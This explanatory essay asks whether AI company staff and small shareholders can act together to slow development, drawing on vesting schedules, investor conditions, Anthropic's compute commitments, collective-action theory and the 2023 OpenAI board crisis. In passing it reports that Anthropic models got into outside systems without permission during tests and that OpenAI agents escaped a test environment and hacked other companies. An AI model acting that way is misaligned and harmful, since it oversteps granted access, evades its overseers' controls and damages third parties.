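# Can staff and small investors in AI companies act together to slow them down?

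## Who works for and invests in AI companies, and what pushes them to hurry?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Thousands of people work for these companies and receive part of their pay in shares. The public has also been able to buy Anthropic's shares since they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026.

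Some employees and investors want AI companies to move more slowly, and at times so do the people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that developers must slow how fast they improve their models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Two months later, his company released its next model and disclosed that it had promised to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Whether employees and small shareholders can act together to slow such a company depends first on who holds which powers and what each would lose by waiting.

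### Who decides

Executives run an AI company from day to day, choosing which models to train, when to release them and whom to hire. A board of directors oversees the executives, appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and approves the largest contracts, share issues and mergers. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few other matters, such as mergers, but they cannot normally order the company to hold back a model. American company law gives employees no formal part in any of these decisions, so a researcher who wants the company to slow down has to persuade or pressure the executives.

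The AI companies differ from this pattern in various ways. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. DeepMind has a single owner, Alphabet.

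### What staff own, and when they can sell it

AI companies promise new employees shares that vest, meaning the company hands them over gradually, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. A common schedule in the technology industry runs for four years, with a quarter of the shares vesting after twelve months and the rest in regular portions after that. An engineer who is promised 16,000 shares and resigns after eighteen months keeps 6,000 and loses 10,000. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold stock to the public, resigning costs her $830,000.

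Another drawback of shares in a private company is that they have no open market. Staff wait for a tender offer, in which the company or investors it chooses offer to buy employees' shares at a set price. Some OpenAI employees had sold shares at a company valuation of $86 billion before the October 2024 funding round, and management wanted to use part of the new money for another tender offer, according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*. Investors in that round valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Employees who disliked the round's terms and hoped it would fail therefore stood to lose a chance to sell their shares.

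A stock market listing eventually lets staff sell shares on any trading day, rather than only in these occasional windows. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell the rest, and the co-founders must wait up to a year. Until then, much of the staff's wealth depends on a share price that a delayed model could hurt. The pressure to hurry may weaken afterwards, because people who have sold enough shares to live on can more easily risk annoying their employer.

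Anthropic has also created a class of voting stock for staff that employees lose if they go to work for a rival. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found this in the contracts attached to the company's prospectus (the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public).

### Small investors and strategic partners

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its initial public offering (IPO) for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The company and a few existing holders sold about 980 million shares, so small investors could buy at most 196 million, worth about $16 billion. At the same price, the whole company was worth about $1.1 trillion. If all these buyers voted the same way, they would represent about 1.5% of the shares and a smaller percentage of the vote,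 because the founders control 50.1% of the vote.

Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. They are strategic partners, companies that invest in an AI company partly because they want its business. Both rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and build models that compete with it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

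These partners have little formal authority. Amazon describes itself as a minority investor with no seat on Anthropic's board or in its trust (Miami Herald, 2026), and Rijo found that it had accepted a 12% cap on its stake. The partners' influence comes from their contracts, so a small shareholder who counted only votes and board seats would miss most of the pressure on the company. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its business could suffer if suppliers cut its computing power or raised the price, and that the three cloud companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, 2026).

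### Money that arrives on conditions

Investors in AI companies often promise a large sum and pay part of it only if the company does something by a certain date. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round also set a deadline. The company raised $6.6 billion while it was planning to become a more conventional for-profit business, and investors could ask for their money back if it had not made the change within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The investors held notes that would turn into a little over 4% of the shares once OpenAI met the conditions. If it missed them, investors could instead bargain for a larger block of shares for the same money, as heise online explained. The round closed even though OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior researchers had announced a week earlier that they were leaving, amid reports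 of a clash between the product and safety teams.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline for a bigger sum. On 31 March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion of this planned to come from other investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April 2025. It would receive up to $30 billion more in December if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning that it had rewritten the rules on who receives its profits and in what order. The deadline could move to early 2026 "in certain circumstances". If OpenAI missed it, the second payment would shrink to $10 billion, halving the maximum investment to $20 billion.

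OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, after a long public fight over the terms. On 26 December, SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its planned investment in OpenAI, which raised its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

Neither condition, as reported, mentioned a model or a release date, so OpenAI could have restructured on time and still spent an extra year testing its next system. The investors put a price on time spent arguing about who should control the company and share in its profits, an argument that staff and outsiders would want to join. An investor can also waive a condition, and SoftBank, which called OpenAI its most important partner, had its own reasons not to withdraw.

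Anthropic's funding depends more directly on growth. In April 2026 Google promised the company $10 billion upfront and $30 billion more if it hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon announced an investment of $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones". By October Google still had $20 billion to pay and Amazon up to $15 billion.

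The chipmaker Broadcom lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in notes, which are loans that Broadcom may later exchange for shares. The notes ordinarily carry 9% interest. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price, which would dilute every other shareholder, including employees. A slowdown that cut revenue far enough would therefore raise Anthropic's borrowing costs just as its income fell. Outsiders cannot tell how large a cut that would take. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets behind Google's funding when it published the contracts, so an employee or small shareholder who proposes a delay cannot work out whether it would cost the company that funding.

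The investors also answer to their own lenders and shareholders. SoftBank planned to borrow the money for its April 2025 payment from Mizuho Bank and other lenders. When the *New York Times* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI might put off its own stock market listing until 2027, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 12% in a day, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was waiting for a valuation of $1 trillion. He confirmed the delay in September, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). So a determined chief executive can keep even a very large investor waiting, at least over when the company goes public.

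### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's prospectus shows in unusual detail how much money one of these companies needs. The company raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November, its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, most of it for the company and the rest for existing shareholders, and business partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

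Against this, Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045. A slightly earlier version of the prospectus put the total at $895.4 billion, with $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Those figures imply average payments of about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Revenue had grown by 47% in a single quarter. Two more quarters of growth at that pace would bring annualized revenue above $116 billion, but if growth stopped, revenue would remain below that level.

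Anthropic could get out of some of these commitments. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on rights to terminate or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. Either side can end the agreements with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to leave, and Anthropic owes them minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers. Its own income has no guaranteed minimum. Usage-based sales, where customers mostly pay for what they use, made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Amodei said on a podcast early in 2026 that being wrong by one year about the rate of growth could bankrupt the company.

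The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more optimistic about the same accounts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he points out that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. He is right that Anthropic is not short of money today, and it could survive a few slow months. The danger lies in the later bills, which its executives agreed to because they expected fast growth.

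A pause in training might also cost less than these sums suggest. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. Customers wanted more than it could supply. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, at prices well above those in its long contracts, which was a main reason for its $567 million operating loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic had paused training, at least some of those computers could have served customers instead. This would work only for a while, because customers can move to a rival's newer model. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates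 that Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86% of what businesses spend on access to language models through APIs.

### Selling the company, or only its people

An AI company that cannot raise enough money can look for a buyer. DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010, was an early example. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and Google agreed, but it never made public who sat on the board or what the board decided. The sale gave DeepMind far more computing power and money than it could have found as a small private company. It also bought out the earlier investors, who no longer had a vote in what DeepMind did.

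DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They wanted a separate legal structure, somewhat like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. By then the founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to leave, because Google owned the company and paid for its research. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

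Large companies have since begun using licence-and-hire deals, in which they pay to use a start-up's technology and hire its leaders instead of buying the company. The start-up continues to exist without those leaders. In July 2025, Google struck such a deal with Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding tool, after OpenAI's plan to buy the company for about $3 billion lapsed. Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a few dozen researchers, but took no shares.

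According to press reports at the time, roughly half of the money went to Windsurf's investors and half to the people Google hired. About 250 employees, many with unvested shares, stayed behind when the founders left. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of the company. Although it had no obligation to do so, Cognition promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds and released them from their vesting schedules.

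A merger normally needs a shareholder vote, but a licence and a set of job offers usually need only the consent of the board and the people who take the jobs. Most of Windsurf's staff therefore had no say in the sale of the licence or their leaders' departure, and almost no time to object together.

### What going slower can mean

A company can slow down in several ways, which differ in cost and in who controls them. The mildest is to delay a release. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 while officials studied the risks to cybersecurity, and that Altman told employees the company would release it in stages. Such a delay gives testers more time, but the company already has the model and can keep using it to build the next one.

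Anthropic has gone somewhat further. After several of its models got into outside computer systems without permission during tests, it suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training exercises. Separately, it delayed the start of training for an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) describes both decisions and Anthropic's admission that it needs ever more capable models to attract customers. The delay was short compared with the eighteen months or so that its executives would need to plan a data centre, but it shows that a company preparing a record share sale can stop for a reason it takes seriously.

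Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Even with a pause several times that long, the company would still have to pay most of its bills.

A company can also refuse a deal, an investor's conditions or a buyer's offer. Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use of its technology, and in February 2026 the Trump administration designated it a supply chain risk. The company has fought the designation in court with mixed results. Executives and directors make these decisions, and staff often hear of them afterwards.

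Employees do the training and testing, so they have more control over it than small shareholders, who have no control over daily work. Anthropic earned $6.6 million in revenue per employee over twelve months, which suggests that losing even a few teams would hurt the company. But its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and a company that needs fewer people to write its software may have less to fear from a walkout.

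On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The prospectus is more guarded. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did, but would adopt the rest of the slowdown Amodei had called for only if they did too.

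## Why do people who want the same thing fail to act together?

Suppose most engineers at an AI company want it to spend three more months testing its next model. Even if they agree about everything, they may do nothing because of what economists call a collective action problem. Each member of a group does better by not contributing to a joint effort, although all would gain if all contributed.

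### Free riders

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, though many social scientists had assumed they would. A joint effort often produces what he called a collective good, which nobody can practically withhold from any member of the group. If a campaign for longer testing succeeds, an engineer who ignored it still gets the longer testing. She is a free rider, someone who enjoys the result of a joint effort without contributing to it.

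Suppose 1,000 employees each value the extra testing at $2,000, making it worth $2 million to them in total. A campaign for it costs $100,000, or $100 each, and each contribution raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. An employee who contributes $100 therefore gains an expected benefit of only $2, so she keeps her money. The others do the same, and they all miss out on testing worth twenty times what the campaign would have cost.

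Small groups can avoid this problem. By Olson's rule, a member will pay for the whole effort alone if her share of the group's gain is worth more than the full cost. If only five senior researchers split the $2 million benefit equally, each would receive $400,000, so any of them would come out ahead by paying the full $100,000. With twenty or more equal members, each would receive at most $100,000, so nobody would come out ahead by paying alone. Olson credited the philosopher David Hume with a similar observation, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours cannot.

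A large group may also succeed if one member stands to gain far more than the rest. Someone who would get a tenth of the $2 million would pay for the campaign herself, and the other 999 members would benefit without paying. But she would spend less than is best for the group. If another $100,000 brought the group a further $500,000, she would get only $50,000 of it, so she would not spend the money.

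Other large groups rely on compulsion or private rewards. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions, however patriotic its citizens, so states levy taxes. An association can offer members-only benefits, such as cheap insurance. In an AI company, the private rewards mostly encourage employees to keep quiet, since an employee who loses her job also loses her unvested shares.

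Olson argued that a member of a large group can't keep others contributing by contributing herself, because nobody would notice if her contribution were missing. A serious limit of his theory is that it assumes self-interest. He thought altruism rarely mattered in practice, but he conceded that the theory was not particularly useful for studying religious or philanthropic groups. Employees who want a slowdown often worry about harm to strangers, which makes them more like those groups. An employee who valued her colleagues' benefit as highly as her own would count $2,000 of expected benefit from her $100 contribution, and she would pay. But many efforts achieve nothing until enough people join, so even a selfless employee may see no point in resigning alone.

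### Two games with different remedies

If an AI company rushes a release, each employee has to decide whether to refuse to work on it. Whether an employee will refuse depends on what she would do if she knew that the others were refusing. The table shows how each outcome scores for her, with higher numbers being better.

| Her choice | Colleagues refuse | Colleagues carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: she refuses | 3 | 0 |
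| Prisoner's dilemma: she carries on | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: she refuses | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: she carries on | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an employee does better by carrying on with the work, whatever her colleagues do. If they all reason this way and carry on, each scores 1, when each could have scored 3 by refusing together. In the assurance game, she wants to refuse if the others do, and her only fear is refusing alone.

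The economist Michael Chwe stresses in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that these situations need different remedies. Getting people out of a prisoner's dilemma means changing what they gain or lose. If colleagues shunned anyone who carried on, and this lowered her score by 2 points, carrying on would score 2 or −1 and refusing would be better in both columns. An assurance game needs no punishment. With the scores above, she will refuse once she thinks the others are more likely than not to refuse too. An assurance contract, a promise that binds its signers only if enough others also sign, can give her that confidence.

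Chwe adds that punishing free riders also takes a joint effort, and that people usually join in only if others do. So a group in a prisoner's dilemma may have to solve an assurance game first.

Employees facing the same campaign can have different incentives. Someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares may prefer to keep working even if everyone around her refuses. A colleague who has already sold enough shares to live on might be ashamed to stay at her desk while her friends walked out, and would join them if she knew they were going to do it.

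### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), allows for differences between people, whereas a two-player game treats everyone in the crowd as alike. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will join. At that number, the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

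His best-known example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. A petition or a walkout could spread through an office in the same way.

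If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one rioter. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, but a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

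In each round, the people who take part are those whose thresholds are at or below the previous round's turnout, and the movement stops growing when turnout no longer rises. Granovetter also found sudden jumps in less contrived crowds. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. No more than about six people joined when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread, was below about 12.2, but nearly all 100 joined when it was just above that.

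Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% will contain one person who starts and nobody willing to join them. So more than half of these crowds will not riot, although they come from the same population as the crowds that do.

Friendships can change whether someone joins. Suppose that an employee will join once half of a group of 100 has joined, and 48 have. Twenty of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and she gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger. She then perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But friendships do not reliably help a movement grow. In computer simulations, they rarely expanded the stalled riot beyond ten people, and they usually broke the chain that would otherwise have brought in all 100.

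Granovetter suggested applying his threshold model to strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, meaning that more of their colleagues would have to strike before they joined. By the same reasoning, employees with a lot of unvested stock should have higher thresholds than those who have already sold their stock. A failed petition is also weak evidence that staff are content, because many more might have signed if a second and third person had.

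Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly, which helps them act together. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. An employee with a threshold of two who signs on impulse after seeing one signature can lead others to sign who otherwise wouldn't have.

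### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

People also conceal what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. He distinguished the preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the one she declares in public. In his model, what she declares depends on the rewards of siding with each camp, which grow with the camp's support, and on the psychological discomfort of saying what she does not believe. She ignores her effect on the outcome because one person has so little influence on it.

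In one of Kuran's numerical examples, everybody publicly supports the government. If people come to expect that more than 20% will side with the opposition, those who most dislike the government switch first. That makes it safer for slightly less hostile people to follow, until everyone publicly supports the opposition. If people expect less than 20%, support for the opposition falls back to zero. In another version, a fifth of the population privately wants the most complete change available, but nobody says so in public because each person expects too few others to join them.

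Growing discontent is therefore not enough to make people act together. Kuran's main historical case is Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure sixteen months before he fell. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. The theory fits these surprises well, but it is hard to use for prediction because a quiet office looks the same whether its staff are satisfied or afraid. An anonymous survey could show which they are, provided that employees trusted it to be anonymous.

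Suppose the survey finds that 60% of staff favour a delay, and the organiser sends the result to each employee privately. Each employee then knows the figure but not whether her colleagues have seen it, so she cannot count on them to act on it. Chwe argues that people who want to act only if others do need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He contrasts a blind-copied email, which hides the other recipients, with an ordinary copy, which shows each recipient who else received it.

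He illustrates this with four people, each of whom will act only if at least two of the others do. They can talk only to their neighbours. In the first arrangement they form a square, so each person talks to two others and learns that both are willing. Counting herself, she knows of three willing people, which is enough for action. But she also knows that her neighbours talk to the fourth person, whose views she hasn't heard. If they found that person unwilling, they might stay at home. Nobody acts because none of the four can rule this out.

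In the other arrangement, which also has four links, three of them all talk to one another, and the fourth talks to only one of the three. The three act because each knows that the other two are willing and that those two have heard each other say so.

Close-knit groups should therefore find it easier to act together than loosely connected people, even though news travels further through loose ties. Chwe cites research on volunteers for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. People with a close tie to another potential volunteer were more likely to take part, while loose ties made no difference. The advantage of close ties disappeared once the researchers also accounted for membership of churches and civil rights groups. Chwe suggests that close ties and group membership may both indicate that a person belongs to a circle whose members know the others are willing.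 However, friends also put pressure on each other, and the data do not separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of common knowledge.

Authorities have reason to fear public messages more than private complaints. When Egypt's president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots followed. The government later shrank the loaves gradually and mixed in cheaper flour. Each customer could notice that her own loaf was smaller, but she couldn't tell how many others had noticed. Similarly, when a manager closes a company-wide discussion channel, employees can still complain in pairs, but it is harder for them to act together.

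### Selling shares and voting them

Small shareholders face a version of this problem too, most clearly when someone makes a takeover bid, an offer to buy enough shares to control the company. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described how free riding can defeat a bid that would improve the company. Suppose each share is worth $100 under the present managers and would be worth $150 under a bidder, who offers $120. A small shareholder assumes that her few shares won't determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds without her, each of her shares will be worth $150, so she refuses to sell for $120. The others refuse too, and the bid fails. The bidder could persuade them to sell by paying $150, but then he would earn nothing from the improvement. Grossman and Hart's remedy was to let a successful bidder take some of the gain from the shareholders who had refused to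 sell.

The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk showed later in the 1980s that shareholders can also feel pressure to sell into a bad bid. Suppose that shares are worth $100 without a takeover and a bidder offers $90. Shareholders expect any shares they keep to be worth only $70 if the bidder takes control. A shareholder who thinks the others will sell therefore offers her shares for $90. If too few others sell, the bidder returns her shares and she has lost nothing. All of the shareholders may end up accepting $90 for shares they value at $100.

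The two results differ because a shareholder who keeps her shares while the bid succeeds ends up with $150 in Grossman and Hart's case, more than the sellers receive, and $70 in Bebchuk's, which is less. Bebchuk proposed asking shareholders, as they offered their shares, whether they wanted the bid to succeed, and letting it go through only if a majority said yes.

These shareholders care only about money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, consider shareholders who also care about harm to others. In their example, a company can make a $100 profit cleanly, or a $150 profit while doing $60 of damage to outsiders. The clean option is better for society by $10. A shareholder who gives each dollar of damage more than five-sixths of the weight she gives a dollar of profit will vote for the clean option, because the damage matters more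 to her than the extra $50.

Suppose these amounts are dollars per share, and a holder of one share gives the damage a weight of 0.9, so it counts as $54 to her. The company is clean and its shares are worth $100. A bidder who plans to make it dirty offers $120 to anyone who sells now. He announces that if he gets more than half of the shares, he will force the remaining holders to sell at $110.

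If the bid is going to succeed, she gets $120 by selling and $110 by waiting. If it is going to fail, she can sell for $120 and buy the share back at $100. Selling leaves her at least $10 better off in either case. Her sale harms outsiders only if her share tips the bid over the halfway mark. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, she counts the $54 of damage as about half a cent. So she sells, others who think as she does also sell, and the company becomes dirty.

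If the shareholders vote on the bid instead, her vote is just as unlikely to decide the result, but unlike a sale, it changes what she receives only if it does. If her vote is decisive, approving the bid brings her an extra $20 and does damage that she counts as $54, so she votes no. She would still sell her shares into the same bid if there were no vote, because selling pays her whatever the others do.

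Takeovers can turn clean companies into dirty ones, but nothing comparable makes dirty companies clean. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". Someone who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 a share for shares that would end up worth $100. Every well-meaning investor would rather somebody else took that loss.

Whether people act together depends largely on how they think about responsibility. Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible only for what they themselves decide. If the holder in the example asked, as Immanuel Kant would, what would happen if everyone did the same, she would weigh the $20 against the full $54 and refuse to sell. A shareholder who felt guilty about damage she had failed to prevent might buy a dirty company to clean it up, but with these numbers she would do so only if she already owned about 93% of it.

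The pure form of this takeover is now rare. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have made it hard to force out the remaining holders at a much lower price. Boards can also use poison pills, defences that in effect make a hostile bidder win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. At Anthropic, the founders hold a majority of the vote, so small holders cannot sell control to anyone. But an employee there or at OpenAI can face a similar choice in a staff share sale funded by investors who want faster growth. If she keeps her shares, the funding round will almost certainly go ahead anyway.

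Voting doesn't guarantee caution, because shareholders who mostly want money will vote for the dirty option, as Hart and Zingales accept. But it does remove the pressure on shareholders to act against their own views. Some investors do seem to care about more than price. Hart and Zingales's *The New Corporate Governance* describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including demands that may reduce a company's market value.

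### When a rival takes the lead

Staff and shareholders who slowed their own company might let a rival overtake it. Suppose company A's next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it comes out on time, and a 1% chance after six more months of testing. A less careful rival, B, is working on a model with a 4% chance. If only the first model to arrive matters, and the delay gives B an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk rises from 2% to 2.5%. The delay reduces the risk only if B's chance of overtaking A is below one in three.

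By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They acknowledged that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. American companies and officials also fear giving up the lead to China.

Olson's work helps explain why companies find it harder to slow down together than to lobby together for a tax cut. A lobby welcomes every new member and can manage without a few, because a firm that stays out takes nothing away from the others. Firms that limit output to raise prices need almost everyone to take part, because a firm that refuses can take sales from the others. Slowing the release of AI models has the same problem, since a company that keeps going can take its rivals' customers.

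Hart and Zingales discuss a clean firm that loses its market to a dirty competitor, which may then do more damage than the clean firm would have. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. They also show that tougher competition sometimes reduces the profit shareholders lose by refusing to produce the dirty way. Suppose a firm sells ten units, which cost $6 each to make the dirty way and $9 the clean way. At a price of $12, choosing clean production lowers its profit from $60 to $30. If competition drives the price down to $8, the dirty method earns only $20, so shareholders give up $20 instead of $30 by refusing to use it. But at that price the firm can avoid the dirty method only by closing, and Hart and Zingales admit that the wish to keep it open might change the vote.

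The calculation about companies A and B assumed that B would behave the same whatever A did. If A's delay persuaded B to test longer and cut its risk to 2%, the delay would reduce the overall risk unless B was certain to overtake. The effect of a leading company's restraint therefore depends heavily on whether it changes what other companies do.

What a leading company reveals can prompt a government to act. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. By June the government was asking OpenAI to hold back one of its models. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's decision to withhold the model contributed, because the model's abilities might have alarmed officials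 even if the company had released it.

The evidence about rivals is just as mixed. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, and in July Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development. Between those two statements, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. That incident may well have moved him more than Anthropic's call did.

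Customers could also matter. If a leading company published the results of an outside safety test, a bank choosing between suppliers could demand the same from the others. But the bank could also buy whichever model was newest, so a company that delays a release is betting that enough customers will wait.

The small number of leading companies gives some reason for hope. A few firms that watch each other closely are more like Hume's two neighbours than his thousand, and each can respond if another breaks an agreement. If their executives would rather slow down together than win the race, they are in an assurance game and mainly need proof that the others have slowed. Anthropic's apparent willingness to adopt most of Amodei's proposed slowdown only if its rivals do would be consistent with an assurance game. But an executive who hoped to race ahead while the others waited could make the same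 public offer. Stopping that executive from racing ahead would take a penalty that applied to every company, which employees at one company cannot impose.

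## What did OpenAI's staff defend when they united in 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and by Wednesday he had his job back. The employees overcame their collective action problem in about a day, but they used their power to reinstate Altman, and their letter did not ask the company to slow down.

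Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony from most of the people involved.

### From the dismissal to the return

OpenAI's nonprofit board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra, and told him at noon on Friday 17 November. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other two board members, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, knew nothing of the plan.

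In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They also wrote that the independent directors held no stake in OpenAI, so those three would neither gain nor lose money by dismissing him.

The directors had far more evidence than they published. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and had written a 52-page document at the directors' request accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the document only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He thought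 that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would find a way to make them go away.

One of the directors' complaints concerned safety reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Employees could not have learned of this complaint from the Friday announcement.

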